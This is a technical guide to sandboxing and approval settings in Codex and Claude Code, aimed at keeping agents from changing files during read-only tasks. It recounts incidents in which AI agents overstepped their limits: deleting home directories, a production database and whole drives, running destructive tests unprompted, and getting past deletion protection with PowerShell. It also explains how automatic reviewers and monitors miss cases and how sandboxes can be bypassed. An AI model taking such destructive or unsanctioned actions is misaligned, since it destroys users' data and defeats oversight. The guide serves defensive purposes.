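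On Windows, Codex may switch to the unelevated sandbox when the elevated setup fails. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails with os error 740 on codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe*, a user reported that both versions had failed, the elevated one before the requested command started. A user in *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable* had a similar failure that persisted after a full reinstallation, although elevated commands still worked. The files are safe when a command doesn't run, but a user in this position will be tempted to turn the sandbox off.

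By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit at startup instead, which is safer for anyone relying on the sandbox to protect files.

Docker may block the operations that the Linux sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. This protects the rest of the machine, but not the project if the container can write to the project folder. For a read-only task, the user should also mount that folder as read-only.

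### Codex's read-only and workspace-write modes

Each of these modes has a matching permission profile, which is the newer way to set access. By default, they give commands the following access:

| | Read-only | Workspace-write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching profile | `:read-only` | `:workspace` |
| Project files | Read | Read and write |
| Temporary folders | Read | Read and write |
| `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` in the project | Read | Read |
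| Most other files on the machine | Read | Read |
| Network | Off | Off |

Workspace-write protects `.git` because it holds the project's history, so `git commit` fails inside the sandbox. The agent can still delete uncommitted work. The sandbox allows `rm payment.py`, and `git clean -fd` can delete untracked files without writing to `.git`. Workspace-write is therefore a poor choice for a user who has said not to edit anything.

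Neither mode hides private files by default. In the `cargo build` example, a malicious build script could not alter the user's shell configuration in either mode, but it could still read the user's login key. With the network off, the script would have trouble sending the key anywhere.

According to OpenAI's sandbox guide, Codex needs approval to run commands in read-only mode, while its permissions guide describes the `:read-only` profile as keeping commands read-only. The guides may describe different approval settings, but either way, a command that runs inside the read-only sandbox can't write.

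Permission profiles are in beta and don't combine with the older settings. OpenAI says that, unless an administrator manages the profiles, Codex ignores the default profile and uses the older settings if any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode` or the user starts Codex with `--sandbox`. A user could therefore write a read-only profile and still get workspace-write because of an old `sandbox_mode` line in another file.

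### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code also uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but its sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. The user turns it on with `/sandbox`. Commands can then write to the project, any folders the user has added, and a temporary folder, so the sandbox resembles Codex's workspace-write mode more than its read-only mode.

Turning the sandbox on can make it easier for the agent to change the project. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a permission prompt, including ones that modify project files. According to Anthropic, this applies even in Manual mode, where edits made with the built-in tools would require approval. Plan mode is an exception, because auto-allow doesn't loosen its checks.

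The built-in edit tools run outside the sandbox, so a user who wants a read-only project has to restrict both those tools and the shell. An `Edit` deny rule covering the project should do both. It applies to the edit tools, and according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code also adds the rule's paths to the sandbox's restrictions. The temporary folder stays writable, which is convenient for running tests.

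Claude Code's protected paths differ from Codex's too. They include Claude Code's settings files and the shell startup files in the project, because a command that could edit these might give itself more access later. Within `.git`, Claude Code protects only the configuration and the hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A sandboxed command can therefore make commits, but it can also discard them.

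### The payment test in read-only mode

Suppose the user in the payment example selects Codex's read-only mode, and the agent runs `pytest tests/test_payment.py` inside the sandbox. Python can read the module and its test but can't save compiled copies of them, so it continues without them.

Pytest may still stop before running the test, because it normally captures printed output in a temporary file and read-only mode leaves it no temporary folder to write to. Adding `--capture=sys` keeps the output in memory instead. The test can then run and fail as the user described, with only a warning about the cache.

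A test with larger side effects may fail because of the sandbox. It can't add rows to a database stored in a project file, and it can't make a dummy charge through a payment provider's trial server because the network is off. Builds usually fail, since their purpose is to write compiled files.

The simplest remedy is to turn off unnecessary writes, for example by running pytest with `-p no:cacheprovider`. This disables features such as rerunning only the tests that failed last time, and it doesn't help with tests that write their own files.

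A disposable copy of the project lets tests and builds write freely. The user copies the folder and starts Codex there in workspace-write, which leaves the original outside the workspace. Copying a large project takes time and disk space. A fresh Git clone is often quicker, but it leaves out uncommitted edits, which may well contain the bug. The copied settings may also point to the original's database, so copying the files doesn't necessarily isolate the data.

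A linked Git worktree is a second working folder that is only partly separate from the first, because both share the project's history. Codex protects the shared history, but Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to most of it.

The user can also keep the project read-only and grant one scratch folder. In Codex, the user would create a folder called `codex-scratch` in their home directory and add this profile:

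```toml
default_permissions = "review"

[permissions.review]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.review.filesystem]
"~/codex-scratch" = "write"
```

The agent can then run `TMPDIR=~/codex-scratch pytest -p no:cacheprovider tests/test_payment.py`, which sends ordinary temporary files to that folder. Tests that write inside the project will still fail.

Allowing writes only to a scratch folder is probably the best compromise for a review, but the session is then no longer strictly read-only. Files in the folder remain after the command finishes, and OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run such files outside the sandbox. Making all of `/tmp` writable would be easier, but would also let the agent delete stale files that might explain a failure.

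### A short test

A user can check the sandbox by trying to create an empty file. In a project folder on Linux, with no file called `sandbox-probe`, run:

```bash
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :read-only ls
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile :read-only touch sandbox-probe
ls sandbox-probe
touch sandbox-probe
rm sandbox-probe
```

The first line should list the project's files, which shows that commands can run in the sandbox. The second should fail, typically with "Read-only file system". The third runs outside the sandbox and should find no such file. The fourth should succeed, which confirms that the sandbox, not the folder's permissions, caused the second line's failure. The last line removes the file. On macOS, `macos` replaces `linux` in the commands, and the expected error is "Operation not permitted".

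This tests the profile, but a running session may have different settings. A user can test the session by asking the agent to run `touch sandbox-probe`, declining any request to run it outside the sandbox, and checking whether the file exists.

For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`. The command tries to write to the home directory because the project is normally writable. Typing it at Claude Code's `!` prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

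### What a local sandbox does not cover

A sandbox restricts a command and the programs it starts, but not services that are already running. A command that can contact such a service may be able to make changes through it. For example, the `docker` command sends requests to a background service that can change files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to Docker's socket, the connection point for that service, effectively gives it access to the whole machine.

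Remote databases and cloud services raise the same problem, because another computer does the writing. For these, the network restriction matters more than the file restriction. If the user allows unrestricted network access so that the agent can read documentation, a read-only file policy won't prevent a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Allowing access only to listed addresses is safer, and an agent that needs to query a database should have a read-only account.

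According to OpenAI, Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers, app connectors, or tools that operate a browser or the computer's screen. An MCP server with a database password could therefore delete records even if every shell command were read-only. In Claude Code, hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which puts the built-in tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary. This can only address the local part of the problem, so remote services still need their own limits.

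### Allowing a command without removing its limits

Permission to run a command should not automatically include permission to run it outside the sandbox, but current products often combine the two. In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. For example, if an old rule still allows `pytest` and the sandbox blocks a write by `pytest` during a review, Claude Code can rerun the command outside the sandbox without asking. Codex's allow rules also let matching commands run outside its sandbox.

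Running approved commands outside the sandbox removes its protection when it is most useful, because whoever approves a test command can't see what the test will write. A mistaken approval can then destroy local files, but would do little harm to them if the command stayed in the sandbox.

Some commands, such as Docker in Claude Code, can't work under these limits, so the user needs a way to lift them. This should be a separate choice that names the command and makes clear that it will run with full access. Changing who reviews a request should not affect the limits. Codex already works this way, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language version of its permissions guide.

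In Claude Code, setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off retries outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on against the user's own setting, so users of older versions should update. Commands the user has listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox. In Codex, the `never` approval policy stops the agent from asking for more access, but the user should also check for old allow rules.

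## When the agent must ask for approval

UT Austin's slides describe the sandbox and the approval policy as answering two questions: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask.

Product labels can make it unclear when an agent will ask for approval. Codex's normal mode is labeled "Ask for approval", but OpenAI says the agent can edit files and run routine commands in the workspace without asking. It asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Someone who chose this mode for a review might wrongly expect the agent to ask before its first edit.

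### Codex's approval policies

Codex now has three policies:

- `on-request`, the usual default, lets the agent work inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further.
- `never` turns off approval prompts. If the sandbox blocks a command, the failure goes back to the model, which has to manage without it.
- `granular` lets the user choose which kinds of request to see, and Codex refuses the others automatically. The five kinds are requests to leave the sandbox, commands that match a "prompt" rule, prompts from MCP servers, requests for extra permissions, and scripts that belong to skills (packaged instructions for the agent).

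A granular policy can suit a review. These settings refuse every kind of request except prompts from MCP servers, for example when the agent needs to look something up in an issue tracker:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "read-only"

[approval_policy.granular]
sandbox_approval = false
rules = false
mcp_elicitations = true
request_permissions = false
skill_approval = false
```

An older policy, `untrusted`, let known-safe reading commands run automatically and required approval for commands that could change anything. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reported that OpenAI had retired `untrusted` and removed the `--full-auto` option. Both changes did happen, but one of the version numbers the article gives is wrong.

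OpenAI retired Codex's `untrusted` approval policy in version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026. Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the change, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) also records that the command line now offers only `on-request` and `never`. When Crosley left the old setting in a configuration file, Codex showed an error and refused to start, which is safer than silently switching to a looser policy. OpenAI's security page still had `untrusted` in its example configuration on 25 August, so anyone who copied it would have seen the same error.

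The `--full-auto` option let the agent write to the workspace without asking when run through `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs. Vaughan dates the option's final removal to version 0.152, but OpenAI's changelog lists it under 0.147.0 and gives `--sandbox workspace-write` as the replacement. Vaughan's replacement command also includes `--ask-for-approval never`, but Crosley found that `codex exec` doesn't accept that flag. It accepts `-c approval_policy=never` instead.

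Anyone who relied on `untrusted` to see each change in advance has lost some protection. When `on-request` replaces it in workspace-write mode, Codex no longer asks about most commands inside the project. The user can restore some of the questions with "prompt" rules for particular commands. The user can also mark the whole project as untrusted, a separate setting that OpenAI has kept. Codex then asks about every command unless a rule allows it.

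### What happens to a deletion

Suppose the user writes "Do not edit anything", but the agent tries to delete a project file with `rm old_test.py`. The result depends on both settings. The table covers cases where no allow or deny rule matches the command.

| Sandbox mode | `on-request` | `never` | `granular` | `untrusted` (retired) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The sandbox blocks it, but the user can approve it | The sandbox blocks it | The sandbox blocks it, and the user can approve it only if sandbox requests are on | Codex asked first |
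| Workspace-write | The file is gone, usually without a question | The file is gone | The file is gone, usually without a question | Codex asked first |
| Danger-full-access | The file is gone, usually without a question | The file is gone | The file is gone, usually without a question | Codex asked first |

Read-only mode with `never` is the strictest combination in the table, even though "never ask for approval" sounds reckless. The agent can't delete the file, and it can't ask anyone for permission to delete it. With `on-request`, a user could allow the deletion with one mistaken click.

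With full access, `never` has the opposite effect. The sandbox no longer blocks anything and Codex no longer asks, so the command runs as soon as the model proposes it. The same word therefore appears in the safest setting for a review and in the most dangerous one. To get the safe combination, the user can start Codex with:

```bash
codex --sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never
```

The settings are worth checking again after reopening an old session. Before version 0.149.0, a resumed session could silently lose its permission profile and use the current defaults. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 0.170.0 for permission updates and child threads that lost their sandbox restrictions. Crosley recommends checking with `/status`, because `/permissions` opens a menu of presets and doesn't show the active one.

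### What on-request catches under full access

OpenAI defines full access as `danger-full-access` with `never`. A user can instead combine `danger-full-access` with `on-request`, which sounds like it would give the agent full access but still show the user serious actions before they run.

Full access removes most approval prompts under the `on-request` policy, because the policy mainly requires approval for leaving the sandbox or using the network, and full access lifts both limits. Crosley concludes from OpenAI's documentation that the other four kinds of request in the granular list still produce prompts. OpenAI also says that a call to an app or MCP tool always requires approval if the tool is labeled destructive, but this relies on the supplier to label it.

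Codex may also ask about shell commands it recognises as dangerous. According to BaseHub's *How do permissions work in Codex?*, an AI-written explanation of Codex's code, `on-request` asks about commands such as `rm -rf` in every sandbox mode. Two changes to Codex's code give this some support. *core: add potentially dangerous command check* uses `git reset --hard` as a test case, and a comment in *fix: prompt for unsafe commands on Windows* says that flagged commands should never run without the user's approval. These sources describe versions before 0.149.0, which removed a related list of known-safe commands, so the check may have changed too.

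A user can add an explicit rule to `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["rm"], decision = "prompt")
```

Codex should then ask before running a command that starts with `rm`. Neither this rule nor a check for dangerous commands would have caught the packaging script that emptied the Cursor user's vault, because the command's text didn't mention deletion.

### What a useful prompt shows

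If an approval prompt shows only the command, the user has to work out what the command will do. Few people can tell from `rm -r tmp/run-*` how many files it will delete or whether those files have copies elsewhere.

In the payment example, the agent wanted to clear out files left by earlier test runs. A useful prompt might look like this:

```text
Delete 12 files from /home/ana/shop/tmp?
Git has no copy of 3 of them.
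You told the agent: "Do not edit anything."

[Keep the files]     [Delete these 12 files once]
```

The full path, after shell expansion, shows where the command will act. For the folder named `~`, it would have shown the user's home directory. The number of files can reveal a mistake that the path does not. A developer who expected to clear out a small test folder would probably have stopped at a prompt to delete 55,550 files, although the runtime would have had to follow the Windows junctions to count them.

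Ordinary code can find the path a command will change, count the files and check whether Git has their latest contents. It often can't do this when the command runs a script or a test, and the approval prompt should then list the affected files as unknown.

The approval request should quote the read-only instruction because the user may have written it an hour earlier and forgotten it. Traut's *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* describes a Codex feature that asked a model to summarise a blocked command, rate its risk as low, medium or high, and give the risk a category such as "data deletion". Codex used a fresh conversation for this so that the existing one wouldn't influence the answer. But a model that hasn't seen "Do not edit anything" can't warn that a command conflicts with it, so the runtime would have to store the instruction and add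 it to the prompt.

Recent Codex improvements mostly show the user more of what the agent proposes. Version 0.167.0 lets the user expand the details of a patch while the prompt is open, and version 0.168.0 shows longer command previews in approval notifications. According to OpenAI, a prompt may also include the written reason for the rule that triggered it. These details help with edits and long commands, but not with a test run like the one in the payment example.

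### Refusing by default

In a read-only task, the user has already ruled out changes. If the runtime asks for approval of each one, the user has to keep refusing and can lose a file through a single mistaken approval. The runtime should therefore refuse changes without asking and let the agent continue with whatever it can still do.

The agent can use its final answer to list what it couldn't do. For example, it might report that the test needs to write to a local database, so it explained the failure from the code alone. The user can then read the whole list and decide once whether to lift the limit. This also works when nobody is available to respond, whereas a session under `on-request` stops at the first question and waits.

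An agent that is refused permission to run a test may explain the bug less well. Letting it run the test in a scratch folder avoids much of this problem without asking the user. If a product does show an approval prompt during a read-only task, pressing Enter or closing the window should leave the files unchanged.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval prompts may stop reading them. OpenAI's best published figures on how often an agent needs approval come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the use of Codex inside OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode.

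OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused 7. If its judgments were right, a person who approved every request without reading it would have been right about 99% of the time. People can easily learn to stop reading when almost every request is fine, which makes the seven bad ones hard to notice.

The figures count prompts. They don't measure fatigue, how long people spent on each prompt, or how often they approved something they would have refused on reflection. OpenAI also notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings. A review in read-only mode could produce more prompts per action, since the sandbox blocks even harmless writes, such as those to a test cache.

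Trębacz and colleagues report some ways users avoid approval prompts. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had a rule that allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the agent could start a second agent with no limits. Other users switch to full access.

Requiring approval for more actions can make files less safe if it leads users to turn the protection off. OpenAI recommends first adjusting the sandbox so that common, safe work doesn't need approval, for example by making a scratch folder writable. An organisation can also prevent users from choosing the most dangerous mode. For example, OpenAI's own managed settings allow only read-only and workspace-write modes.

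### Automatic reviewers

Codex's automatic reviewer is part of Auto-review, the optional feature that also appeared in OpenAI's refusal tests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with the narrower job of deciding whether a particular action should run.

The reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person for approval. These include requests to run commands outside the sandbox, edits outside the writable folders, blocked network requests, and app or MCP calls that need approval. Actions that the sandbox already allows are not reviewed, so in workspace-write mode the agent can delete a project file without review.

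For each request, the reviewer gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. It doesn't get the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

The reviewer then assesses the risk and whether the user has authorised the action:

| Risk | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Low or medium | The action can go ahead if the policy allows it |
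| High | The action needs enough authorisation from the user, and no deny rule may match it |
| Critical | The reviewer refuses |

The reviewer fails closed, so the action doesn't run if Codex can't build the request, the review session breaks, the answer is unreadable or the review times out. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reason, and the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can type `/approve` to let the agent retry one refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

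These tests are better suited to preventing serious damage than to enforcing a read-only instruction. The reviewer can read "Do not edit anything" in the transcript, and Trębacz and colleagues say that it considers the user's intent. But the strict authorisation test applies to high-risk actions, and changing a comment or clearing an old test folder might count as low risk. Read-only with `never` is a better choice for a user who wants no changes at all, because the reviewer then has no requests to approve.

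The reviewer is also a language model and can be wrong. In tests reported by Trębacz and colleagues, it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had gone too far, including irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of three kinds of prompt-injection attack, but 90.2% when other categories were included, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers explain that the reviewer allowed most of the cases it missed because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed. That standard is reasonable for preventing disasters, but it is too lenient when a user has forbidden all changes.

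The same researchers found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from OpenAI's internal use in March 2026. They compared it with requests that users had approved, so the figure mainly shows that Auto-review seldom blocks requests users would approve. It is weak evidence of how often Auto-review allows something that a careful person would refuse.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews many shell commands whether or not they cross a sandbox boundary, so it has a chance to stop a deletion inside the project that would never reach Codex's reviewer. But the classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it has less evidence than Codex's reviewer about what a command will do.

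## Running without a sandbox: danger-full-access

According to OpenAI, Codex's third sandbox mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the extra file and network limits that the operating system places on the agent's commands. A command can then change any file the user's account can change, including the project's `.git` folder, which `workspace-write` keeps read-only. It can also contact any server.

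Codex normally answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, but OpenAI says that full access makes it fetch live pages by default. Live pages expose the agent to more prompt injection, and no sandbox limits the damage if the agent follows a planted instruction.

Two launch options turn the sandbox off, and a third is easy to confuse with them:

| Launch option | Sandbox | Approval prompts |
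| --- | --- | --- |
| `--sandbox danger-full-access` | Off | Follow the approval policy |
| `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | Off | Off |
| `--ask-for-approval never` | Follows the sandbox mode | Off |

The first two are closer in practice than the table suggests, because `on-request` rarely asks once the sandbox is off.

### Why people use it

The sandbox sometimes blocks legitimate work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that turning the network off stops a build from downloading the packages it needs. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* turned on full access because the sandboxed agent could only create files by running Python scripts, and later lost about 240 GB of data.

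Other users want fewer interruptions, or run Codex in a container where its own sandbox can't start.

A blocked download doesn't require full access. This configuration lets a build fetch packages from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, but keeps the limits on files:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
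domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

Without the last section, commands could reach any address. The configuration suits ordinary development but not a review, because the agent can still edit the project.

### The July 2026 deletions

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using Codex's highly autonomous Ultra mode for a cleanup task. A review subagent got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the home directory. Shumer stopped the process after it had deleted most of the files.

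Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) says that Sol had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests". It also mentions a third developer, Joey Kudish, who reported that Sol had deleted files it should have left alone.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering at OpenAI, replied that the company had investigated a handful of reports. The deletions were most common when users had turned on full access and were not using Auto-review. Sottiaux said the model had tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

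Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the commands, but this mistake is easy to make in a shell. These two lines are safe to run:

```bash
HOME=/tmp/test-home sh -c 'echo "$HOME"'
echo "$HOME"
```

The first line prints `/tmp/test-home`, because it changes the variable for one command. The second line prints the user's real home directory. If the second line were a cleanup command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"`, it would delete the real directory. Double quotes would have protected the user in the tilde case, but they don't help here because the shell expands variables inside them.

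The `HOME` mistake explains Shumer's loss but not Lemos's, since clearing a temporary folder doesn't normally delete a database. Workspace-write would have blocked the deletion of Shumer's home directory, unless that directory was the workspace. For a remote database, the block on network access would have mattered more.

These reports describe mistaken deletions and don't show that Sol broke a read-only instruction. Shumer had asked for a cleanup, which normally involves deleting something.

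*The Agentic Blast Radius* claims that none of the reported deletions happened behind a sandbox or approvals. That is stronger than Sottiaux's "most commonly", and the article itself describes an April case in which Auto-review approved the deletion of a whole project. The agent had decided that its rewrite from Python to Go was complete enough to clean up. (The article blames Sol for this too, although OpenAI didn't release Sol until July.)

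### OpenAI's fixes

On 16 July, OpenAI released Codex 0.144.5, which recognised more forms of forced `rm` command and gave clearer reasons for rejecting them. According to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026), the check still didn't look inside nested shells or one-line scripts.

It is unclear how much this check helps under full access. *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* says the check forces Codex to ask for approval, while *The Agentic Blast Radius* says it blocks the command whatever the approval policy. The difference matters under the `never` policy, where Codex can't ask for approval.

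Sottiaux also promised that OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions in the model's input), guide more users towards safer modes, and add safeguards to the runtime. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes these promises from InfoWorld. Sottiaux said a detailed post-mortem would follow within days.

OpenAI released the changes in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Decoder, says that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened its automatic checks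 on risky deletions, and trained the model to avoid destructive behaviour.

Both accounts are secondhand, and neither explains how Codex works out a command's target. The new instruction and the training should make mistakes rarer, but they rely on the model. The target check and the stronger automatic checks can stop a deletion after the model has proposed it.

Damage reports continued after August. In November, lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex 0.166.0 with GPT-6 Sol had broken the software that manages a Linux server's services, and put the cost at over $10,000. This is one user's account, and a check on deletion targets might not cover such damage.

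### An audit that deleted a home directory

A case from 4 August is closer to a read-only task. According to *Data as Code* (2026), a Windows user asked Codex only to audit the files where it records earlier sessions, and Codex deleted the user's home directory.

Codex had written a Bash command that put one of these session files where Bash expects a program, so Bash tried to run the file as a script. The file began with OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, which included examples of commands it must never run, such as `rm -rf $HOME`. The examples were inside backticks, and Bash runs text inside backticks as a command.

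The agent apparently meant only to read the file. A check on the command's text could easily have missed the deletion, which was in the session file it named. The command also discarded error messages, so the user had no early warning.

*Data as Code* claims that the mistake bypassed the Codex sandbox because Bash ran the file directly. That explanation is doubtful, because a working sandbox also limits Bash and anything Bash starts. More likely, the sandbox was off or had failed.

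### Reports from Windows and a Mac

Windows users had reported large losses months before GPT-5.6. Several posts in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) involve GPT-5.4:

- On 7 March, a user with full access found the project empty and files missing from the desktop and other folders. The user said that no command or warning had come first.
- Another user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project, and it began deleting the whole C: drive. The user noticed only when errors appeared for files that Codex couldn't delete. About 700 GB was gone. The user accepted part of the blame and warned others about full access.
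- A third asked Codex to move a cache from one drive to another, and lost about 700 GB from the destination drive.

In another post, a user asked Codex to move a project folder and lost other projects beside it. The command in the post puts a path with spaces inside nested quotation marks, which can make Windows split the path in the wrong places. This may have caused the loss, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. The other reports are also users' own accounts, with no confirmed explanation.

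The Mac report in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* is different because full access was off. On 22 September 2026, a friend of the poster installed Codex Desktop, and everything in the Mac's Documents folder disappeared that day. The session used workspace-write, limited to a new Codex folder inside Documents, and the task was to fill in a spreadsheet.

The poster found no command in the session log that deleted or moved the missing files. The Mac's Trash changed five seconds before the app created its folder and started the first conversation, before the agent had run any command. The poster suspected the app's setup process, which is possible because the sandbox restricts the agent's commands but not the app itself. Another program or a person could also have emptied the folder, so the poster's report doesn't show that the workspace-write sandbox failed.

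### Should full access mean full obedience?

One view is that users who turn off the sandbox have accepted the risk. A Slashdot commenter wrote "that's your fault" about giving an agent full access, and said they always give agents a fresh copy of the work instead. Full access also has legitimate uses, such as in a disposable container, where a user may want the agent to delete whatever it needs to without interference from the runtime.

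Other commenters replied that a product for ordinary users shouldn't behave in surprising ways. The label also matters, because the command-line mode has "danger" in its name, while the Windows users knew it as "Full Access", which sounds more like a convenience. If OpenAI had to stop people from turning the mode on unintentionally, some of them presumably never chose it.

OpenAI has largely accepted the second view. Sottiaux said the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave", even with full access and no Auto-review. This seems right, because a user who allows an agent to delete files hasn't asked it to delete them. Few users want an agent to erase their home directory, and those who do can run the command themselves.

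The runtime can detect only a few deletions that are clearly unintended. It can refuse to delete a home directory or a whole drive, but the user may want a folder called `old_tests` deleted. A read-only instruction removes this uncertainty, because the user has said not to delete anything.

### What a runtime can do for a read-only task

When a user with full access writes "Do not edit anything", the runtime could apply the stricter permission and run the task in a read-only sandbox. The operating system would then block shell commands from changing local files. In Codex, the user has to switch to the read-only sandbox themselves.

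If the sandbox can't start, the runtime could refuse to begin and tell the user why. This would also prevent writes, because no command would run, but the user wouldn't get a review. Both measures work only if the runtime detects the read-only instruction.

The runtime could instead leave full access on and check each deletion. A careful check would:

1. Expand variables using the values that the command will actually receive.
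2. Follow links and Windows junctions to the real files.
3. Compare the result with a list of protected places, such as the home directory and the folder above the project.
4. Refuse the command if it reaches one of them, or if the check can't tell.

Some tools do part of this. The code editor Zed's *delete path tool* checks whether a link leads outside the project and, if so, shows the user the real target before deleting anything. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, Cursor staff confirmed a bug in which a setting meant to protect files outside the workspace checked writes but not deletions. They suggested turning on Cursor's file-deletion protection, which an agent had bypassed with PowerShell in another case.

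Add-on hooks can extend the check. According to *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, cc-safety-net inspects up to ten levels of nested shells and scripts, and in strict mode it blocks commands it can't parse. Another hook, Destructive Command Guard, lets a command run if its check times out. Blocking is better when nobody is watching, because a failed check then stops the command.

Target checks are worthwhile because they reduce the damage from mistakes like Sol's. Unlike the read-only sandbox, though, they don't enforce the user's read-only instruction. A check that protects the home directory would still allow `rm payment.py`. Even a rule against every deletion wouldn't stop an edit, and a script can delete files that aren't named in the command that runs it.

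### A container with a read-only project

A container can provide the barrier when Codex's own sandbox can't. The container gives programs their own view of the file system, and a folder on the user's machine appears inside only if the user mounts it there. If the user mounts the project as read-only, the kernel rejects writes to it even when Codex has full access inside the container.

The following command assumes that the user has built a Docker image called `codex-review` with Codex and the project's tools installed:

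```bash
docker run --rm -it \
  --mount type=bind,source="$PWD",target=/work,readonly \
  --workdir /work \
  codex-review codex --yolo
```

The project appears at `/work`. To check the mount, the user can ask the agent to run `touch /work/probe`, which should fail with "Read-only file system". Deleting the container's home directory wouldn't affect the user's own unless it was mounted too. Mounting Docker's socket or starting the container with `--privileged` could let the agent get around the restriction.

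In the payment example, pytest can use the container's temporary folder but can't save its cache in the project. If a test must write beside the source code, the agent can copy `/work` to `/tmp/shop` and run it there. The copy includes uncommitted edits, and the original stays unchanged.

The container still has network access, partly because Codex needs it to reach the model, so a test could change a remote database. OpenAI also warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI's example development container has a firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses, and includes bubblewrap so that Codex can use its own sandbox where the container allows it. For a review, the user should check that the container mounts the project as read-only.

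*Inside the Codex sandbox* says that Codex normally restricts commands in the user's existing environment partly because setting up a container takes work, since some projects depend on tools installed on the machine itself. Codex's cloud version avoids this setup by running in a container that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer. By default, the agent has no internet access there, and OpenAI removes any configured secrets before the agent starts.

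### Forbidding full access in an organisation

An organisation can stop its staff from choosing full access with a managed requirements file. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gives an example that includes this line:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

It blocks `danger-full-access` and `--yolo`. OpenAI's example also forbids the `never` approval policy, but an organisation that runs unattended reviews should leave `never` available, because pairing it with read-only mode is the safest combination. *The Agentic Blast Radius* suggests a setting called `min_sandbox_mode` for the same purpose, but OpenAI's example uses a different name.

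Organisations that use permission profiles can instead list the profiles they allow and leave out `:danger-full-access`. OpenAI recommends keeping the older line as well until every machine runs Codex 0.138.0 or later.

Whether the rule applies can also depend on how the organisation distributes it. OpenAI (2026) uses cloud-managed requirements, macOS management settings and local files for its own staff. When Codex relies on the cloud and has no valid saved copy of the requirements, it tries to download them. If the download fails, Codex continues without them, so a network fault could make full access available again. A local file that only administrators can change doesn't depend on that download.

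The rule only restricts Codex, so staff could still use another agent without a sandbox. Claude Code has its own managed setting, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, which prevents users from skipping its permission checks.

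## Checking that nothing changed and undoing it if it did

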